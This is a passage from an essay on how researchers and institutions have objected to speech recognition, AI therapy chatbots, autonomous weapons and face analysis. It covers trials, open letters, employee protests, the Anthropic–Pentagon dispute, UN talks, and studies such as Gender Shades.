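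Buchanan was more deliberative than Weizenbaum on this point. Weizenbaum had argued powerfully that engineers should not settle questions of purpose by calculation, but he left those questions to each scientist's conscience and proposed no procedure by which patients, defendants or telephone users could take part. His 1972 remark about responsibility could have given him a usable limit, that a decision should not be handed to a computer if the person affected is entitled to an answer from someone. He did not develop it into a test, and McCarthy's graduate student still had no guidance.

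### Speech recognition since 1976

Engineers built the speech recognition systems that Weizenbaum had asked them not to build. In 1976, Harpy, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, could recognise sentences from a vocabulary of about a thousand words, the target ARPA had set. Speech recognition is now standard even on cheap phones. Weizenbaum was wrong about the cost, and a precautionary argument that relies on a technology staying expensive does not hold for long.

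Weizenbaum was right about surveillance. In 2015 *The Intercept* reported, from documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA could turn recorded phone calls into rough text and search it for keywords, which is very close to what he had predicted from the press reports of 1975. Lederberg's forecast also came true, as the same technology took over a great deal of transcription. It also gives deaf people live captions and lets people who cannot use their hands write. Weizenbaum's test required somebody to demonstrate a pressing need before the research began, but the people with the strongest need were not applying to ARPA for money. The success of the products does not refute his argument, because the harm he predicted did happen and would be very hard to undo. But it shows how much such a test can miss when people consider only the sponsor's purposes.

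### Therapy programs, trials and laws

Colby kept going too, and later sold a program called *Overcoming Depression* for home computers. The first good evidence on Lederberg's question about usefulness came in 2017, when Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile tested Woebot, a chatbot that delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, on 70 young adults. Half used the chatbot for two weeks, and the others received an electronic book about depression. Symptoms of depression fell only in the chatbot group, while anxiety fell in both. Lederberg had guessed that a machine might help as much as a book, and in this small, short trial the chatbot helped more with depression.

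Woebot mostly followed scripts written by people, whereas a later chatbot, Therabot, generates its own replies with a language model. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot in 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest waited. Among participants with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 without it, and the advantage remained at eight weeks. Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

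It is easy to do better than a waiting list, and the trial does not show how Therabot compares with a human therapist or with some other pleasant activity that takes six hours. The staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over participants' safety, for instance when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that the program had written.

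These results support McCarthy's position, since the program reduced symptoms when tested with medical precautions. They also count against Weizenbaum's claim that people need empathy from another person before they can be helped with emotional problems. They don't test his claim about self-image, because Heinz and colleagues measured symptoms, use and the bond with the program, but not whether patients had come to think of themselves as objects. The high rating for the bond can support either side. McCarthy could call it evidence that the treatment works as therapy should, while Weizenbaum would have seen in it the same attachment his secretary formed to ELIZA.

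Outside a supervised trial, programs have done worse. In 2025, Moore and colleagues tested language models and commercial therapy chatbots and found that the programs showed stigma towards people with some mental illnesses and sometimes encouraged delusions. Better models may remove these failures, as usually happens with a functionality objection. But Moore and colleagues also argued that a therapeutic relationship needs someone with an identity and something at stake. This is nearly the same as Weizenbaum's argument about relationships, and better replies would not answer it.

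Weizenbaum left the decision not to build computer therapists to conscience, but legislators have begun to restrict AI therapy by law. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for some supporting tasks such as keeping notes, but they may not let it communicate with clients as a therapist or make therapeutic decisions by itself. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar restriction the same year. Utah allows mental health chatbots if the companies disclose that the user is talking to a machine and protect what the user tells it.

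The Illinois law has no exemption for a program that does well in trials, although its stated purpose of protecting people from unqualified providers sounds like an objection about safety and competence. A chatbot with better results than the average therapist would still be illegal there as a therapist, and in that respect the legislators went as far as Weizenbaum did. They also avoided the fault that McCarthy and Buchanan had found in his book. The rule covers a service offered to the public, so a graduate student can find out whether a project breaks it, and research like the Dartmouth trial does not depend on anyone's disgust. Utah's rule is closer to McCarthy's view, and it includes an answer to Lederberg's first question, since it tries to make sure that users are not confused about what they are talking to.

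None of these laws does much about people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot that nobody advertises as a therapist. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* opens in September 2023, just after OpenAI had given ChatGPT a voice. OpenAI's head of safety posted that she had just had "a quite emotional, personal conversation" with it about stress. She was using speech recognition to talk to a machine about her feelings, which combines two of the projects Weizenbaum wanted scientists to leave alone.

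## Autonomous weapons: open letters, boycotts and employee refusal, 2015 to 2026

Weizenbaum feared that speech recognition would help automate the battlefield, but he left each scientist to decide alone whether to refuse such work. Four decades later, AI researchers began to organize their refusal through open letters, a boycott and protests inside companies.

They objected to autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. This definition comes from *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. Someone still switches the weapon on but may not know whom or what it will strike. An armed quadcopter that searches for people matching a description is an autonomous weapon, but a remotely piloted drone is not, nor is a cruise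 missile if a human chose its target.

Some weapons have met this definition for decades. Israel's Harpy circles until it detects a radar and then dives onto it. The strongest objections are to weapons that seek out people. Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition because a person still orders the attack, even if they have only a few seconds to check the recommendation.

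### Danger, and the decision to kill

The precautionary critique of autonomous weapons is mostly about what would happen once they were cheap. The number of drones an army can fly would no longer be limited by its number of pilots, because one officer could launch thousands of autonomous drones. Small drones need mainly commercial parts and software, which anyone can copy, rather than the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. Critics therefore expect the weapons to spread from major armies to dictators, militias and terrorists. They also worry that governments will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers are at risk.

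Autonomous weapons could also escalate a conflict by accident. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon, compares this danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Exchanges can suspend trading when that happens, but no outside authority can suspend a battle between rival swarms.

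Most of these dangers increase as the weapons improve. A drone that reliably finds its target is more useful to an assassin than one that often misses. A developer therefore cannot answer this objection by testing the product, because the harm depends on who else obtains it and how they use it.

The deliberative critique is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurately it does so. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by such a weapon, because neither the programmer nor the commander chose the act and punishing a machine makes no sense. The philosopher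 Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that taking a life lawfully requires a human to consider the particular case, and Weizenbaum had earlier made a similar argument about judges.

The usual answer to the dignity objection is that soldiers already kill people without considering them individually, as when they fire artillery. It is hard to see why an algorithm would make such a death less dignified. A critic can reply that a gunner could have held fire and can be asked later why they did not. This reply is a better argument about responsibility than about dignity, and it depends on how much control the person in charge of an autonomous weapon has.

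The UN and the ICRC want a treaty that covers both critiques. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), they would prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. Better engineering could make a weapon's effects predictable, but they would still reject the weapon if it targeted people.

### Arkin's case for the machines

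Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for building autonomous weapons, in research that the US Army funded and in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He began with how badly human soldiers behave. In a 2006 Army survey of American troops in Iraq, about one in ten admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

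Arkin gave several reasons for thinking a robot could do better. It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of a target, even if waiting means it is destroyed. It feels no fear or desire for revenge. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it doesn't ignore evidence that contradicts expectations. If it works alongside soldiers, it can also record and report any crimes they commit.

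Arkin designed a component called an ethical governor, which sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. The governor checks each proposal against the laws of war and the rules for the mission. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if the mission's rules give no positive reason for using force. Arkin claimed only that robots might eventually obey the law more often than soldiers do. He opposed a permanent ban but supported a moratorium until someone had shown that robots could meet that standard, which puts the burden of proof on the builder.

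Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, replied that robots could not tell a fighter from a civilian. The laws of war do not define a civilian in terms a programmer could use, and recognising one may require understanding that a frightened person with a rifle is trying to surrender. A commander must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Sharkey's point about recognition is a functionality objection, and it has weakened as AI has improved. Weighing civilian lives against military advantage still requires judgement, although soldiers have no formula for it either.

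Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made a stronger reply in 2015. They pointed out that Arkin's argument assumes robots would fight the same wars as the soldiers they replaced, and that the robots' owners would want them to obey the law. If well-trained armies break the rules as often as Arkin says, it is odd to expect dictators and terrorists to install an ethical governor.

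Arkin could be right that robots would make a smaller share of attacks unlawful, even if his critics are right that the total number of unlawful attacks would rise. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and unlawfully kill civilians in 5% of them, or five attacks. Robots do so in only 1% of attacks, but they are so cheap and so safe for their owners that there are now 1,000 attacks, ten of them unlawful. At these rates, robots reduce the number of unlawful attacks only if attacks become less than five times as common. Laboratory tests of the robot cannot show whether that will be so.

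Much of the benefit Arkin describes could also be achieved without an autonomous weapon. If a governor can recognise an unlawful attack, engineers could fit it to weapons that people fire and let it block a shot but never start one. Arkin's proposal would still have an advantage where a human has no time to decide or where radio links fail, and armies cite both as reasons for wanting autonomy.

### The 2015 letter

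Russell had the idea for the open letter, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). He and Walsh announced it on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, helped organise the letter. In *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), Tegmark counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories, including 14 current and past presidents of the field's professional bodies.

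A copy of the open letter on autonomous weapons from Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of campaign groups, lists 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others as signatories. They included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives the number of researchers as 4,500. The total number of signatories has since reached 34,378, most from outside the field.

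The argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is almost entirely precautionary. The signatories thought armies could deploy such weapons "within years, not decades". They expected that if any major power pushed ahead, an arms race would make autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They didn't argue that it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill. They also acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce the owner's casualties, and that AI could protect civilians in other ways.

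The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This wording helped unite people with different views because it left room for defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles and did not require signatories to agree on how much control is meaningful. Someone who thinks a commander should approve every shot could sign the same letter as someone who only wants the commander to set the area and the time limit.

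The signatories compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons. They also wanted to protect their field's reputation, fearing that a public backlash against AI weapons would curtail AI's other benefits to society. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be harder to verify than one on chemical weapons. Inspectors can look for stocks of a nerve agent, whereas a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing its appearance.

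Evan Ackerman, a robotics journalist, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* that no letter or treaty could stop people from building weapons out of such cheap and widely available technology, so engineers should work on making armed robots ethical. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh answered that the same reasoning would count against the ban on chemical weapons, which has kept most armies from using them even though some governments have broken it. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attacker, because it reduces large-scale production.

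The forecast has held up fairly well. By August 2026 the UN and the ICRC were saying that a race towards more autonomous weapons was "already well underway", as quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The letter asked governments for a ban but did not commit its signatories to anything, so in July 2018 the Future of Life Institute organised a pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis also signed the pledge, as did DeepMind as an organisation.

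### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's leading universities, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In April, Walsh and about 50 other researchers announced a boycott of all collaboration with any part of KAIST. They said they would not visit the university or host its staff until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

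KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that the university had no intention of developing such weapons and would do no research "counter to human dignity". The organisers called off the boycott within a week.

The boycott took little time or effort, and the researchers got the assurance they had asked for. But KAIST presented its statement as a clarification of existing plans, and the centre stayed open. The centre's announced projects had included command systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, and object tracking and recognition. An engineer could use the same object-tracking software in a rescue drone or a weapon. Outsiders can't tell whether the boycott prevented a weapon that KAIST would otherwise have built, because the assurance came without inspections.

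### Google and Project Maven

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify people and objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the software, and few of its staff knew about it. Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Dublin, says in Mozilla's *The Tech We Won't Build* (2022) that she found out after a colleague mentioned that her team would have to help build data centres isolated from outside networks. She asked why anyone wanted something so expensive, and he told her about Maven.

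Analysts and commanders still decided what to do with Maven's results, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Nolan objected mainly to mass surveillance for the purpose of killing. She described plans for a system that would track everyone in an area in nearly real time and let users click on a house to see who had visited it. Some colleagues answered that Google should be a neutral platform and let customers do more or less as they liked. Managers told staff that the project would protect American troops.

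The press revealed the contract in March 2018. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google should not be in the business of war. The number of signatures later reached about 4,000, and around a dozen people resigned over the contract. Nolan also left, and later spoke at the UN for the campaign against autonomous weapons. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and in October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

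Google also published AI principles in June 2018. The applications it said it would not pursue included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Google could also argue that the "main purpose" wording allowed software like Maven's, on the grounds that its purpose was to analyse images.

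Google's employees had caused it to abandon a system already in use. The Pentagon, however, kept Maven and gave the work to other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir, so anyone who had said that somebody else would build it was right. The employees could answer that they had never expected to stop the Pentagon, and that refusing to take part in something you think is wrong doesn't depend on stopping it. This is a good answer to a deliberative question about one's own work, but a much weaker one to a precautionary critic, who wants to reduce the danger itself.

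### What researchers believed in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that the protesters were not a vocal minority. In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 researchers who had had papers accepted at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of it.

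Each person saw two of three kinds of military work, chosen at random, and said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country doing each kind. Averages are on a scale from −2 (strong opposition) to +2 (strong support).

| Military work | Strongly opposed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
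| Logistics | 6% | +0.5 |

Opposition to autonomous weapons therefore did not come only from a general dislike of armies, though the respondents did distrust armed forces. Those working in the United States rated their trust in its military at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public. Of the respondents, 59% supported Google's withdrawal from Maven and 9% opposed it.

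Zhang and colleagues then asked those who opposed a kind of work what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Among opponents of work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project themselves, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and a quarter said they would speak out in public or to the media. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31% of everyone who answered about these weapons.

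The response rate was 17%, and people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. But the survey also covered forecasts of AI progress and plans to emigrate, so opponents of weapons had no obvious special reason to respond. Respondents were cited somewhat less than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities, where refusing military work is usually easier.

Surveys are weaker evidence of what people would do than of what they think. At Google, about 4,000 people signed and about a dozen resigned. These numbers don't show whether the 31% were bluffing or would really have left, because Google gave way before most of the signatories had to choose whether to resign, and a threat to resign can work without anyone leaving.

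### Why so many agreed

Belfield, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives two explanations for the researchers' early successes. The first is that they were what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and want the same policy. AI researchers went to the same few conferences and had similar professional norms. They also had access to diplomats and company leaders, and they got involved before the terms of the debate were settled.

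The other explanation is that the employees were hard to replace. Estimates of how many people had the right skills ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Hassabis said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet". Google was also more exposed than a company like Palantir, because it depends on the public using its products. According to Belfield, employees, managers and the government all had to agree before leading companies would build weapons, so the employees had a veto.

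Neither explanation fully accounts for the difference between weapons and logistics in the survey, because the same people, with the same salaries and conferences, were far less opposed to other military work. Part of the reason may be that most researchers had nothing to give up by refusing to build autonomous weapons. Few of them worked on weapons, and a ban would not have closed any research programme they cared about. Weizenbaum, by contrast, had asked his colleagues to give up speech recognition, which some of them had spent years on. People who worried about an arms race and people who thought machines should never kill could also both support the objection without having to persuade each other.

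Belfield expected universities to train many more specialists, which would weaken the employees' position if demand did not keep up. He also thought newcomers might not share the older researchers' culture, and that people who wanted to work with armed forces might become more united than those who did not. He thought the protests had paused the relationship between the Pentagon and technology companies and "perhaps lastingly complicated" it.

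### The pledge goes, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The pause lasted a few years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made military work more respectable in Silicon Valley, and competition with China gave companies another reason to do it. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Hassabis, who had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge, defended the new principles in a post with his colleague James Manyika. They wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security.

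Later in 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic, which was already supplying its Claude models for classified work, barred the department from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

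Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for national defence but that current AI models were not reliable enough for them, and he offered to help the department improve reliability. This is a functionality objection with a precautionary element, and it is much narrower than the ICRC's position. It would no longer apply if the models became reliable. Amodei also objected to mass surveillance because it is incompatible with democratic values, an objection that greater accuracy would not resolve.

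The department's strongest argument was that it already had to obey the law, and that elected governments, not a private company, should decide how a country defends itself. This is a serious point, since nobody had voted for Anthropic's conditions. But a supplier that turns down certain work does not stop a government from doing it, and the department was free to buy from someone else. The law also left much of the question open, since American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

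On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

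OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's decision. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but the company accepted the "lawful purposes" wording. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their companies to hold to Anthropic's two limits, and OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned. In April *The Information* reported that Google had agreed to let the department use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. Hundreds of Google employees had just asked Pichai to refuse.

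Employees in 2026 were therefore still willing to object, as in 2018, but they had less power over their managers and, in Belfield's terms, had lost their veto. In 2018 a company that gave up a small contract could expect public approval and little retaliation. By 2026 the contracts were larger, rivals were ready to take them, and the government had shown that it would punish companies that refused.

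### The UN talks

Researchers asked governments for a ban as early as 2015, and Belfield credits them with helping to put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

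In early September 2026, governments at UN talks agreed a text describing what a lethal autonomous weapon is. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States, Russia, India and Israel as leading opponents of treaty negotiations, citing Lex International, a Geneva foundation that funds work on the issue. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), complained that the text left out some of the progress governments had made, but considered it a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. According to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. The CCW committee chair's draft plan would have given negotiators 15 days in each of the next two years to write a binding protocol.

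The decision came at a conference in Geneva that ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Magnus Løvold, who writes for a Lex International newsletter, described the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the proposal was to "elaborate" an instrument, and it no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

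Governments will spend 2027 and 2028 writing a text before deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules.

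Løvold thinks governments that want a ban will have to pursue it outside the convention. After talks under the same convention failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions, willing governments negotiated separate treaties, which opened for signature in 1997 and 2008. The United States and Russia have not joined either treaty.

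## Face recognition and reading character from faces, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven used AI to detect people in drone video. Other computer vision software analyzes faces to identify people or to guess what they are like, and critics have objected to both uses.

Face recognition and reading character from faces both usually start with a neural network, trained on a very large number of photographs, that turns a face into a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person give similar lists. When someone unlocks a phone with their face, the software compares the new list with one it has stored. When police look for a suspect, the software compares the suspect's list with a whole database and returns the closest matches. To infer a trait, a developer collects the lists for people whose trait is already known and trains a second program, often a very simple one, to predict the trait from the numbers.

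A developer can check whether face recognition software has named the right person. Guesses about sexuality, criminality or emotion are harder to check, because the developer has to rely on what people say about themselves, on court records, or on somebody's opinion of a facial expression.

Critics have raised three objections, which call for different remedies:

- Unequal error rates: the software makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Developers can fix this with better data and testing.
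- Invalid inference: a face does not contain the information that the vendor claims to read from it. More data will not help, so nobody should sell the product. This is a functionality objection that no later version can answer.
- Illegitimate surveillance: nobody should be able to identify or sort people like this, however accurately. The remedy is to have no such system, and making it more accurate may make things worse.

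### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website. They ran them through an existing face recognition network and trained a simple classifier on the resulting numbers. They tested the classifier on pairs of people who were not in the training data, one gay and one straight, so guessing would be right half the time.

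With one photograph of each person, the classifier correctly judged 81% of the pairs of men and 71% of the pairs of women. With five photographs of each person, it got 91% and 83% right. Human judges got 61% and 54% right. Everyone in the sample was white and openly gay or straight.

The test is easier than finding gay people in a population that is mostly straight. In *Author Note*, their replies to critics, Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Nine of the ten men the classifier rates most likely to be gay are gay, but only 47 of the top 100 are. A hostile government could draw up a short list that was mostly right, but a longer one would include more straight men than gay men.

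Two American gay rights organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called the work "junk science". Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, machine-learning researchers at Google, and Todorov, a psychologist at Princeton, made a more specific criticism in January 2018. Their paper, *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, disputed the idea that gay people's facial structure is slightly unusual for their sex, which Wang and Kosinski had linked to hormones before birth. They thought the classifier was picking up how people present themselves.

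Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about things like glasses, beards and make-up. Given a pair of women, one lesbian and one straight, you will be right 63% of the time if you guess that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight and toss a coin when both or neither wear it. Six more questions, including ones about hair length and working outdoors, raise this to 70%, almost the network's accuracy from a photograph. They also suggested that straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, which makes the chin look bigger and the forehead smaller.

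The survey showed only that presentation could explain the result, since the people surveyed were not the people in the photographs. Later work gave the critics more support. In 2019 John Leuner repeated the study with new photographs and found that a classifier could still do better than chance, even when he blurred the pictures so heavily that little but colour remained. Kosinski and Wang cite his study as a successful replication, along with a 2022 paper whose title attributes the effect to "presentation in self-posted facial images".

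In a 2024 study, Kosinski and his colleagues tried to remove the effects of self-presentation by using laboratory photographs of 591 people with neutral expressions, no make-up and their hair pulled back. The software's predictions of their political orientation had a correlation of about 0.22 with their answers to a questionnaire, after allowing for age, sex and ethnicity. That accounts for about 5% of the variation between people, which is interesting to a psychologist but is of little use for judging any one person.

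It was therefore too harsh to call the finding that a computer can often guess sexual orientation from dating photographs "junk science", but the explanation based on facial structure was much more doubtful. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, argue that such research takes something intrinsically social out of its context. People choose dating photographs to tell others something about themselves, so it is not surprising that software can detect some of this.

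The remedy depends partly on which clues the software uses. A company that claims to detect sexuality from bone structure is selling an invalid product. But a government could still search dating photographs for gay people, which would endanger them whether the clues came from their facial structure or their glasses. It would also endanger straight people wrongly identified as gay.

### Gender Shades and the companies' response

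Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) provided the best-known evidence of unequal error rates. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels faces as male or female, a kind of trait inference rather than identification.

In two existing sets of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated their skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three points as darker. The products were right for 88% to 94% of the faces overall, but their mistakes were spread very unevenly.

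| Company | Error on lighter men, 2017 | Error on darker women, 2017 | Error on darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained the results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone. Its portraits were sharp and consistent, and its members' skin colour varied most. Microsoft's software made no mistakes there on men or lighter women, but had an error rate of 24% for darker women.

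The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. All three released new versions within about six months. By August their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen sharply, as the last column shows. Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which were not in the original study, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group at that time. This suggests that naming companies made them act, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown.

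IBM reported an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, because it excluded results in which its software was less than 99% confident.

Researchers used to optimising systems could respond well to this criticism, because the critics had supplied a benchmark and companies could improve their scores on it. But a program that gets better at labelling gender may not get better at recognising people. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many of the programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Programs developed in Asia generally had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data can make a large difference.

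To make its software fairer, IBM assembled a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had uploaded to the website Flickr under permissive licences. Those people had not agreed to help train face recognition, so IBM's attempt to fix unequal errors gave critics of surveillance another reason to object.

Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) describes how Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software wrongly matched him to blurry footage of a shoplifter. They held him for 30 hours. More accurate software might have spared Williams, but it would not help a protester whom the police identified correctly. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face match alone, which protects people from the software's mistakes without requiring the software to improve.

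### The paper on predicting criminality

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that its researchers' software could predict from a picture of someone's face whether they were likely to be a criminal. Biometric Update's *Scientists, sociologists speak out against biometrics research that allegedly predicts criminals* reports that the university claimed 80% accuracy and no racial bias, and intended the software for law enforcement. The researchers had submitted their paper to a conference whose proceedings Springer Nature was planning to publish.

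More than twenty scholars, who named themselves the Coalition for Critical Technology, contributed to early drafts of an open letter to Springer, the paper's publisher. More than 1,500 researchers signed it, according to iTnews' *Scientists want 'Minority Report' pre-crime face recognition AI stopped*. The signatories asked Springer to withdraw the paper, condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and acknowledge its part in encouraging such research. They also asked all publishers to refuse similar studies.

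Their main argument was that researchers have no direct measure of criminality, only records of arrests and convictions, which depend partly on where police patrol and whom courts believe. A program trained on such records learns who gets convicted, which is different from who commits crimes. Equal accuracy for every race would not solve this, because researchers would be measuring accuracy against the same records. Sonja Solomun of McGill University, one of the letter's drafters, said that criminality cannot be predicted at all.

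Even if the labels were perfect, 80% accuracy would be little use to the police. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 will commit a serious crime, and the software is right about 80% of them and 80% of everyone else. It would flag 80 future offenders and 1,980 innocent people.

Springer Nature replied that it had rejected the paper after peer review. MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020) includes the publisher's later clarification that the series editor decided to reject it on 16 June and told the researchers on 22 June. By that account, the editor made the decision before the letter appeared but after the outcry over the university's announcement. Harrisburg withdrew its press release and said its staff were updating the paper to address the concerns.

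The publisher therefore met the coalition's first demand without accepting the argument behind it. A publisher that rejects one paper through peer review can still publish a better one on the same subject, which the signatories wanted to rule out.

### Plutonium and refusal

In a 2019 article, Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, called face recognition "the plutonium of AI". He argued that describing faces with numbers encourages people to sort one another by appearance, which revives discredited ideas about race and gender even if nobody intends it. He thought the technology's dangers far outweighed its benefits, and that governments should control it as strictly as nuclear waste and allow very few uses.

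Stark's first argument is more convincing when applied to a program that sorts crowds by ethnicity than to a phone that checks whether its owner is holding it. His comparison to plutonium also has a practical weakness, because software is easy to copy. But it does show why lower error rates would not have satisfied him, since making plutonium equally dangerous to everyone would not make it acceptable.

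Chelsea Barabas, who helped edit the letter to Springer, came to refusal through her own research. According to Prospect, she was a doctoral student at MIT on a team that hoped to improve the risk scores courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that even a better score would help sustain an unjust system by treating the defendant as the source of risk. The team instead modelled the judges, estimating the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of their liberty.

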